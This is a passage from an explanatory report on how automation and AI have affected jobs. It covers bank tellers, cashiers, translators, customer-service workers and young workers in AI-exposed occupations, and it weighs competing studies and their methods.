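Several other causes could have reduced the number of branches over the same period. Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, compared three possible causes (technology, mergers and weak banks) across 3,143 counties and 26 years, and concluded that none could explain the decline alone. They stress that their results are correlations.

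A branch was 21% more likely to close if its bank had recently merged, and 215% more likely if the two banks' networks overlapped. But mergers were also common before 2010, when the number of branches was still growing. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) explains that large banks at that time bought smaller ones mainly to extend their physical reach. Branches later became less worth keeping after a merger, and phone banking is a plausible reason.

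**The end of the deregulation boom.** Once banks had expanded into the areas that deregulation opened to them, they were bound to open fewer new branches, even without phone apps. This helps explain why branch numbers stopped growing, but it explains less well why banks then closed existing branches.

The number of bank tellers fell by about a tenth between May 2007 and May 2011. The 2008 financial crisis and the recession probably account for much of this drop, since phone banking was still new and the number of branches had only just peaked. Keil and Ongena found that banks with many bad loans were more likely to close branches. The crisis is a less convincing explanation for the following decade, because banks did not keep getting weaker.

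Low interest rates make branches less profitable. Banks make money on deposits by paying savers less than the market rate, so when that rate is close to zero, a branch that exists to gather deposits earns little. The consultancy Curinos reports in *Competition for Deposits Has Slowed Branch Closings, For Now* that closures slowed while banks were competing for deposits and may speed up again as rates fall. Teller numbers barely changed between 2023 and 2025, which fits this explanation better than one based on phones alone.

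Narayanan and colleagues compared branches of the same bank in the same year, so national interest rates can't explain which of them closed. In recent years, banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas where savers were quickest to move money for a better rate, and under 2% where savers were slowest. Savers who move money quickly tend to be younger, better educated and more comfortable with digital banking.

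The most direct challenge to Oks comes from Keil and Ongena, who searched banks' annual reports for mentions of technology. They found that branch closures were more closely linked to systems for processing information inside the bank than to customer services such as online banking. Mentions of customer technology were even linked to a higher chance of opening a branch. Counting words in annual reports is a crude way to measure technology, and the two phone studies have stronger designs, but the result suggests that back-office software may be responsible for some of what Oks attributes to the iPhone.

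Oks's distinction is better supported than the headline. Phones let banks close branches without losing most of their customers, which probably made the decline in teller jobs deeper and more lasting than a recession or a run of mergers would have. But the iPhone was not the only cause, and nobody yet knows what share of the 267,000 lost teller jobs it accounts for.

### Self-checkout and cashiers

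Self-checkout is the usual example of so-so automation because the machine does little of the work. The shop saves on wages, but customers do the scanning and bagging, two of a cashier's main duties, without pay.

A shop may gain little from replacing cashiers with self-checkout. Suppose the machines save 100 cashier hours a week, worth about $1,580 at the median wage of $15.81 an hour. If they cost $400 a week to run and lead to $1,000 a week in extra theft, the shop gains about $180 a week. Cashiers lose 100 hours of paid work, and the gain to society is even smaller if we count the customers' time.

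The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* puts the number of cashiers in the United States at 3.1 million in 2025 and projects 200,600 fewer by 2035. That is the largest drop in jobs for any occupation in the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, but the percentage drop, 6%, is about half that expected for tellers. The bureau attributes the decline to self-checkout and online shopping but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Because the figure is a forecast, it doesn't measure how many jobs self-checkout has already removed.

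Counting cashiers may miss much of the effect of self-checkout. Many cashiers work part-time, and a shop can cut their hours or move them to other work while keeping everyone on the payroll. The bureau notes that cashiers may now oversee self-checkout stands, collect online orders for customers, or stock shelves.

Walmart, Target and Dollar General announced that they would reduce self-checkout, citing theft and unhappy customers, according to a report from Voice Media Group. The report adds that late-night shoppers at a Target in Dallas may still find no cashiers. If the chains are right about theft, some of the machines may have cost more than they saved. But the chains' explanation doesn't establish how much theft there was, and they may have had other reasons for the change.

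None of these figures isolates the effect of self-checkout on jobs. That would require comparing shops that installed the machines with similar shops that did not, using data on paid hours, theft, customers' time and staff moved to other tasks. It is reasonable to believe that self-checkout has reduced demand for cashiers, but without such a comparison, any specific number of lost jobs would be a guess.

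### Jobs that disappeared quietly

The number of bank tellers depended more on whether customers still had a reason to visit a branch than on how impressive the technology was. Cash machines were remarkable for their time, but teller numbers rose for decades after they arrived. Numbers fell when customers could photograph cheques and check balances at home, which did not require a frontier model.

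Most of the losses probably came through branch closures and unfilled vacancies. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year until 2035, all to replace people who leave, while the number of teller jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. Banks could make that reduction by leaving a minority of vacancies unfilled. For cashiers, the share left unfilled could be even smaller, with about 521,300 openings and a decline of around 20,000 jobs a year.

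This shows how many job losses attrition could absorb, but not how past tellers left. Between 2020 and 2023, teller numbers fell about six times as fast as the bureau now expects, and CU Times' *Teller Pay Lags Inflation* (2024) attributes the 2023 fall to layoffs. The employment survey only counts people in work, so it can't show whether the decline came from attrition or layoffs.

Tellers who stayed did better than many workers affected by robots. Their median hourly pay rose from $11.02 in May 2007 to $18.10 in May 2023, faster than prices, although CU Times reports that it fell slightly behind inflation in the final year. Workers have little to organise around when their trade shrinks by a few per cent a year, pay holds up, and there is no single event comparable to the closure of a car plant.

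The harm to older customers is more visible. Jiang and colleagues found that after 3G arrived, people over 45 became 12.6% more likely to have no bank account or to make little use of banks, while younger people became 24.9% less likely. In their working paper, they considered a legal limit on branch closures, which would also have protected some teller jobs. In the version published in 2026, Jiang, Yu and Zhang favour subsidies to help older savers switch to digital banking, which would leave tellers with even fewer customers.

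## Translators and customer-service workers: narrow software first, general models after

Narrow software took over some of the tasks of translators and customer-service workers long before ChatGPT, and general models then took over more. Comparing the effects of the two technologies within one occupation is fairer than comparing, say, welders with copywriters, whose work differs in many other ways. The evidence is better for translators, because many of them find work through freelance websites that record every job.

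### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

Google launched Translate in 2006 as a statistical system that looked for patterns in huge collections of text that people had already translated. A phone app followed in 2010. In 2016 Google began introducing neural machine translation, in which a network learns to translate whole sentences and produces much more natural translations. All these versions are narrow systems because they only translate.

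Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, using Google searches to measure local interest in Google Translate. They found that the number of translators grew more slowly where interest rose more. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% rise in use.

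Places that adopted Google Translate may have differed in other ways, such as in how many immigrants lived there. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable and ran placebo tests, which check that a method doesn't find effects where there should be none, and the relationship remained. In an essay on the research, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than would have without machine translation. That is around 2,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the losses from industrial robots, but translation is a small occupation.

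Employers never created these jobs, so the profession could still grow. Michigan Public (2024) cites official figures showing that the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation. The OECD paper *Not lost in translation* tracked online job vacancies in ten countries and found that advances in machine translation did not replace language professionals between 2015 and 2019. But even if vacancies held steady, there might have been more without the software.

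The main weakness of the American study is that it measures use by searches for Google Translate. wxrks, a company that sells translation software, points out in *Is Google Translate replacing translators?* that ordinary people look up Google Translate to read a web page, while most paid translation comes from large companies with long-term contracts. This is a reasonable objection, but if searches were merely a noisy guide to business use, they would tend to hide an effect, not create one. wxrks also says that translation agencies don't advertise jobs, which matters less for the 28,000 figure because Llanos-Paredes and Frey derived it from employment data.

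They did use job advertisements to examine whether other employers still wanted people who spoke foreign languages. In places that used machine translation more, demand fell for all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German) relative to places that used it less. Frey notes that the declines were milder in IT and engineering. If a hotel stops looking for a receptionist who speaks German, the job still exists, but German speakers lose an advantage in getting it, and a count of translators would not include that loss.

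### Two generations of AI in the same marketplace

*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* offers the most direct comparison of narrow and general systems. It examined one large online labour market in 2016 and 2017, when Google introduced its neural translation engine, and again in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Google switched language pairs to the neural engine at different times, so researchers could compare pairs that had switched with pairs that had not. Suppose translation sales fall by 20% for the pairs that switched and by 5% for the others over the same months. The 5% fall presumably reflects something that affected the whole market, so the engine would account for the other 15 percentage points. This works only if sales in both groups would have followed the same trend without the engine.

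It also separated regular translation from "transcreation", the adaptation of text such as a slogan or joke to work in another culture. The neural engine reduced demand for regular translation but had no detectable effect on transcreation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the research found a 13 to 20% fall in the number of regular translations sold. Translators earned less because they had fewer jobs, not because they charged less for each one.

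ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of work, and by substantially more than Google's engine had. A translator who had responded to Google's engine by moving into advertising or literary work would have been fairly safe in 2017 but at risk in 2023. This is good evidence that general models can displace people from tasks that narrow systems do not take over. It is also a reason not to predict the effects of one generation of AI from those of the last.

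### Freelance translators after ChatGPT

Several other studies have used freelance platforms to measure ChatGPT's effect. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains why these platforms would show an effect early. An employee has a contract and mixed duties, only some of which a model can do, whereas a client who wants one document translated can choose not to hire anyone.

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators with freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT had barely touched. The study matched people with similar experience, prices and ratings, and followed the resulting 2,276 workers from May 2022 to October 2023, excluding November and December 2022. The two groups had parallel trends before ChatGPT. Afterwards, translators took on 9.0% fewer jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by an estimated 29.7%. The fall in jobs grew over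 time, especially after March 2023.

The earnings figure needs more caution than the jobs figure. In the full sample, translators took on a translation job in only about one month in five, so most monthly earnings are zero. The analysis uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to adjust the data first, and their choice of adjustment can change the resulting percentage a lot. The same method put the rise in web developers' earnings at 66.5%, although the number of jobs they took on rose by only 6.4%.

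Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a simple model of competition. Better AI lowers freelancers' costs by saving them time, but it also shrinks their market because clients can do more themselves. Freelancers gain from each improvement until AI reaches an "inflection point", after which the second effect is larger and each improvement hurts them. When the researchers extended the analysis to more fields and to the release of GPT-4, they found fields where freelancers went from gains to losses, but none where the reverse happened. This fits the model, though two releases a few months apart are a limited test of it.

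Other estimates vary widely. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues found in *Winners and losers of generative AI* that demand for skills such as writing and translation was 20 to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. *AI and jobs. A review* also cites Demirci and colleagues, who found a 30% fall in postings for writing jobs, and Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in writing-related services had only 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less.

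Some of the variation comes from what each study counts. Suppose 500 freelancers share 1,000 jobs, two each. If the number of jobs falls to 700 and 100 freelancers leave, the remaining 400 have 1.75 jobs each. The total number of jobs has fallen by 30%, but a study that follows only the freelancers who stayed would find a 12.5% fall in jobs per person. According to the review, Liu and colleagues found that the number of writing and translation jobs and the number of active freelancers both fell after ChatGPT, with jobs falling faster.

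The results also depend on whether freelancers moved toward programming. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that those who did not start bidding for more programming work made fewer bids and lost a substantial part of their income. But people who can learn to program may differ from those who can't, so this is weak evidence that retraining would help the average translator.

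*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that for each $1 businesses most exposed to AI cut from their spending on online freelance marketplaces, they spent only $0.03 more on AI. If the AI's work is comparable, the saving is far larger than in so-so automation. But a large saving on a small expense does little for the wider economy. By Restrepo's formula, a company that spends 0.1% of its costs on translation and saves 97% of that raises its productivity by less than 0.1%, which will not create many jobs for former translators.

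### How the two effects compare

| Technology and period | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2010–2023 | Translator jobs in the US (Frey) | About 28,000 fewer than expected |
| Google's neural engine, 2016–2017 | Regular translations sold on one platform (*AI and jobs. A review*) | Down 13–20% |
| ChatGPT, to October 2023 | Jobs per freelance translator (Qiao and colleagues) | Down 9.0% |
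| ChatGPT, to September 2023 | Freelance demand for skills such as writing and translation (Teutloff and colleagues) | 20–50% below trend |
| ChatGPT, first two years | New translation projects on large platforms (Financial Times) | Down almost 50% |

The last figure comes from the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, which uses an index of freelance work from the Oxford Internet Institute. The figure is not adjusted for anything else that may have reduced demand over those two years.

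The study that applied one method to both Google's neural engine and ChatGPT found a larger effect from ChatGPT. It deserves more weight than a comparison of the table's figures, 13 to 20% for Google's engine and 9% for ChatGPT, because one figure measures sales across a platform and the other measures jobs per person on what may be a different platform.

ChatGPT's effect appears to have been larger than that of narrow software and to have reached more kinds of work, but it is less certain that it was faster. Large losses followed general models in under two years, while losses from narrow software built up over 13. Part of this difference again comes from the data, because freelance clients can stop buying in a week, while staff jobs disappear over years. The neural engine also affected freelancers quickly.

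No study fully separates the effects of the two technologies, because translation engines kept improving after 2022. The publicity around ChatGPT may also have prompted some clients to try an engine they could have used years earlier, and researchers would then attribute to ChatGPT a job loss that narrow software caused. The 28,000 estimate may instead attribute some of ChatGPT's effect to narrow software, since its final year came after ChatGPT's release. Translation engines from Google and its competitors had already taken much of the easiest work by the time ChatGPT appeared, so nobody knows how many translators a general model would have displaced if it had come first.

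### Less pay for checking a machine

American data on employees also point to two stages. According to the Financial Times, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and by 2026 their share of all US jobs had fallen by almost 20% from its peak. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with the official growth of 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, though the two series may cover different groups of workers. The later decline took about five years, so part of it may predate ChatGPT.

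Pay has worsened too, though accounts differ on when. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a news item on the Llanos-Paredes and Frey study, reports that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered as they moved to harder work. The Financial Times finds that their pay relative to other workers peaked around 2010 and then declined, and that typical translators now earn less than the economy-wide average. Both could be true, since translators' wages can recover while other workers' wages rise faster.

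Many translators still have work, but the job has changed. Agencies increasingly use software to translate a text and pay a person to correct the result, which the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly rate.

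Post-editing may not be much quicker for someone who does it properly. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, has to read the source text and the machine's version side by side, and called this "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such jobs, and less skilled people are replacing them. Some companies have begun to drop the human check.

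These interviews with a few translators can't show how common such pay cuts are. But a count of lost jobs would miss the cuts, as it would miss the wage losses from robots.

### From phone menus to language-model agents

Customer service has been automated in more stages than translation. Phone menus came first. A caller presses a number, and the system follows fixed branches until it plays a recording or connects the caller to a person. Scripted chatbots did much the same in text, matching words in a customer's message to a list of expected questions. Both fail when a customer has a problem that the menu or list doesn't cover.

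Phone menus are a standard example of so-so automation. Acemoglu told Brown that they have survived partly because some companies that use them, such as U.S. airlines, face little competition. It is hard to estimate how many jobs the menus eliminated because they spread gradually through almost every large company, leaving no obvious group of similar companies without them for comparison.

A language-model agent can interpret a message in the customer's own words. If a company connects the agent to its internal systems, it can also act on the message, for example by finding a parcel or issuing a refund. It could therefore replace the worker whom customers reach after going through the phone menu.

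Some companies first used language models to help their staff. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 support agents at one firm, some of whom received suggested replies from a tool built on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. *AI and jobs. A review* reports that agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced improved by up to 30%, while the most experienced barely improved and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who followed the suggestions more often learned faster, and they kept some of the improvement when the tool was down.

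The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested a tool that suggests replies to workers, which automates much less than an AI agent that sends replies itself. It also measured productivity, not job losses. If workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, a company with the same number of issues needs about 13% fewer hours of work. It could cut staff, answer customers sooner, or take on more customers.

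In another experiment from the same review, Jia and colleagues studied a telemarketing company where a custom-built chatbot approached customers first and passed the interested ones to 40 human sales agents. Skilled agents sold more and enjoyed the work more, but weaker agents slowed down and reported stress because the chatbot had removed the easy conversations. Customer service could become harder in the same way for the workers who remain, since they will get the questions the software could not answer.

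### Announced cuts and actual cuts

Company statements about AI and customer service often mix up the amount of work a system does, the number of posts the company no longer fills, and the number of people it dismisses.

The most famous case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. This was an estimate of the assistant's workload, but many later accounts reported it as 700 dismissals, including Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees"). Klarna also bought much of its customer service from outside contractors, so when it needed fewer agents, the losses would largely have fallen on people who were not on its payroll.

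Klarna partly changed course in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that the company would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. Chum similarly reports that Klarna found it still needed experts for complicated cases. The assistant kept handling simple questions, however. The case shows that Klarna cut too far, but it doesn't show that most of the jobs came back.

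Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents to other businesses, so it had a commercial interest in making the claim. The company then explained that it had stopped filling many support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. The drop of about 4,000 is therefore a fall in one department's headcount, and it gives little indication of how many people ended up without a job. It did leave fewer support jobs for people looking for work.

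Other companies report time saved and no job cuts. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), a service adviser at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a request. The company's tools cut the time spent on each case by 64%. At that speed, the number of cases would have to almost triple to keep the same advisers busy. If it doesn't, the company could shrink the team by leaving vacancies unfilled.

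Broader data show less disruption than these cases, at least for the first two years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots, including customer support. They ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, although employers had reorganised tasks. But Denmark is a small, rich country, and the study period ended before many companies had agents that could resolve a case without help. A study of Danish workers would also miss losses at foreign call centres that serve Danish companies.

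### Call centres in the Philippines and India

The largest losses could fall in countries that the American and European studies leave out. Western companies have spent decades moving customer service to the Philippines and India. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people in the Philippines, where most of the agents in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worked.

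Lower wages in these countries reduce the saving from automation. Suppose handling a query costs $6 with an American agent, $2 with a Filipino agent and $0.50 with an AI agent. Replacing the American saves $5.50 per query, while replacing the Filipino saves only $1.50. But the Filipino agent may still lose work first if the company has already moved its simplest queries to Manila, because those may be the ones a machine can answer. The company can also cut this work easily, since its contract lets it order fewer hours without dismissing anyone itself.

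Freelance work already shows signs of a similar problem. The Financial Times notes that people in poorer countries benefited from the boom in online office work during the 2010s and are now highly exposed to losing that work to AI. This describes a risk rather than measured job losses, and a stronger claim would require evidence on total employment in Philippine and Indian call centres.

A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American company's model can't vote for the legislators who regulate that company. Even heavy job losses in the Philippines might therefore create little direct pressure on Congress to regulate AI.

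### Does customer service need a frontier model?

Companies often don't disclose which model answers their customers. Klarna named OpenAI as its supplier, but OpenAI sells models of several sizes and prices, so readers can't tell from the name whether a given chat goes to a frontier model. A company can also send simple questions to a small model and difficult ones to a larger model or a person.

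Much of the work does not seem to need the best model available. The tool that made support agents 15% more productive used GPT-3, which was a frontier model in 2020 and is now far behind models that run on a gaming computer. Jia and colleagues found benefits from a chatbot made for a single task. Some of the gain also seems to come from fixing bad software. At L'Oréal, an ordinary button that issued the discount code would have replaced most of those 15 screens without any language model.

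Handling a case alone is harder than suggesting a reply, because no human will catch a mistake. An AI agent that can issue refunds has to follow the company's policy, recognise unusual cases and resist customers who try to trick it. A better model may be worth its price even if it resolves only a few more cases, because people cost much more than software.

Suppose a company receives 100 queries, and each one the AI can't resolve costs $5 in a human agent's time. A small model costs 1 cent per query and resolves 60 of them, so the total bill is $201. A frontier model costs 10 cents per query and resolves 70, so the total is $160. The company would choose the frontier model despite paying ten times as much for it, and ten fewer queries would reach a human agent.

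That advantage ends once a small model can also resolve 70 queries, because switching to it would cut the company's bill to $151. Frontier models may therefore take over the harder parts of customer service first, with cheaper models doing the same work soon afterwards.

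## Young workers in jobs exposed to general models

The strongest evidence that general models are already reducing employment beyond translation and customer service comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. They found no widespread job loss across the economy.

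### How the payroll study works

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so ADP gaining or losing a client doesn't look like hiring or firing. This gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during that period. The sample also overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations.

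They ranked occupations mainly by a score that Eloundou and colleagues developed, using GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and counts half if it would need extra software:

Exposure = (tasks a model could speed up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

If eight of an occupation's 20 tasks are of the first kind and six are of the second, it scores (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55. The score doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses a model, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a second measure, Anthropic's data on what people use its Claude models for. Anthropic separates conversations in which Claude mostly does a task for someone from those in which it helps them do or learn it.

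### A 19% gap without widespread job losses

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. That is a 19% decline in the more exposed occupations relative to the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

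A relative gap of this kind doesn't show how many jobs were lost, because the same gap can appear if exposed occupations lost young workers or if less exposed occupations gained them.

| | Exposed jobs at the end | Less exposed jobs at the end | Relative gap | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the payroll data | 89 | 110 | 19% | −1 |
| Less exposed jobs boom | 100 | 123 | 19% | +23 |
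| Both shrink | 73 | 90 | 19% | −37 |

The gap also counts people twice if they take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one. Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs, and ten young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Exposed jobs fall to 90 and less exposed jobs rise to 110, so the gap is 18% even though everybody has work.

Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the sample at the start, so growth in other occupations did not quite make up for the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large gap between its exposed and less exposed workers barely shows in the overall figures.

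### Fewer people hired

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. If firms had been dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI, that rate should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and colleagues on California unemployment claims, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

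The declines were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above average in this kind of use. The link weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly used Claude to help with their work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, though newer data on Claude's use are less clear for young workers. This is the study's best evidence about the mechanism, because it is hard to see why a rise in interest rates would affect jobs differently depending on how people use Claude.

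One possible explanation is that language models can supply the knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that relied more on written knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for education.

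Base pay changed little with exposure, so employers seem to have adjusted hiring rather than pay. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some highly paid exposed jobs.

A firm in trouble may stop hiring altogether, and if such firms happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs, the drop in employment will look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any difficulties shared by the whole firm.

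Earlier versions of the study led with this comparison, which showed a relative decline of 13% in data up to July 2025 and 16% up to September 2025. The August 2026 version leads with the simpler 19% gap. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction, but their precision varied across samples. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The 19% figure needs no modelling choices, as they point out, but it also does not adjust for other factors. The evidence that AI is the cause is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, even though the gap is larger.

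### A decline that began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline started too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer. They examined 238 million American job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Employment would have fallen later, as firms stopped replacing people who left.

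Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet doubt that firms across the country could have reorganised around a new, unreliable chatbot in six months. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data protection for businesses, came out only in August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6% of large American businesses told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

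They also say that the OpenAI API, which lets developers build models into their own products, arrived only in March 2023. In fact, March 2023 is when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. Firms could already build on GPT-3, and the support tool that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied was built on it. A few employers could have started early, but hardly enough of them to explain a national fall.

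A general hiring freeze can also look as if it targets young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. At the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every other age group stays the same size because younger workers have aged into it.

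Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which people aged out of the youngest group barely changed, and that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this effect can explain. They found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work earlier. But Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, which is evidence against the idea that AI replaces juniors in particular. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since AI may lead employers to post vacancies they have little intention of filling.

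*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, a New York Fed study by Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), also found that vacancies in more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022, with no clear further break afterwards. Research described in The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared.

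Government records give some support to the other side. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release across most sectors. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and an immediate fall is suspicious for the reasons Iscenko and Curto Millet give.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. In their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) said that the decline in their within-firm comparison became significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The 2024 date is uncertain because it comes from a version of the comparison made before the data changed. But it moves the main disagreement to the years after 2024, when an effect of AI is more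 plausible.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as vacancies in exposed occupations peaked. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms expand and hire less. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to rates.

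Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. They found that exposed occupations were on average less sensitive, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates did not change that figure. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The interest-rate explanation is harder to reconcile with a gap that kept widening after rates had peaked.

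Swedish research described in ProMarket suggests that both explanations may be partly right. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers attribute the overall fall in vacancies to those increases, but conclude that AI has shifted hiring away from the youngest workers.

Over-hiring during the pandemic may also explain the decline, since technology firms in particular took on many people and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they left out technology firms or all computer occupations. They also found that young employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 took young employment in exposed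 jobs below its earlier relative level, which a simple correction for over-hiring would not do.

Education is a more serious problem for the study. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference fell to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brought it to 8, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

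It isn't obvious whether to adjust for education. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. But if graduates have had a bad few years for some other reason, the unadjusted estimate wrongly counts that as an effect of AI. Education can't be the whole explanation, because even in occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The true effect could lie anywhere between the estimates with and without the adjustment, or outside them if some other difference between the occupations matters.

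### Weaker results in government surveys

Data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate, are less worrying. *AI and Jobs: The Final Word* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations in unusual numbers either. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five measures of exposure, two of which showed slightly worse unemployment for exposed workers, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

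By 2026, unemployment had risen almost equally among the most and least exposed workers, because exposed workers had done considerably worse over the previous year or so. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), used the same method and found increases of 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed and 0.85 among the least. This makes the 2025 result less reassuring, though it isn't evidence of mass displacement.

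Unemployment is also a poor measure of reduced hiring. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer. The survey also interviews too few people to track a narrow age group in particular occupations reliably. Eckhardt and Goldschlag did look at young workers separately and found unemployment rising slowly among both exposed and unexposed workers.

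Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds in work has fallen among those with and without degrees, and slightly more among those without. Call-centre and data-entry jobs employ only about 3% of young workers, so losses there can't explain a decline this broad. Graduates who miss out on office jobs may be taking work that would have gone to people without degrees, but something else could equally be reducing employment among young people in general.

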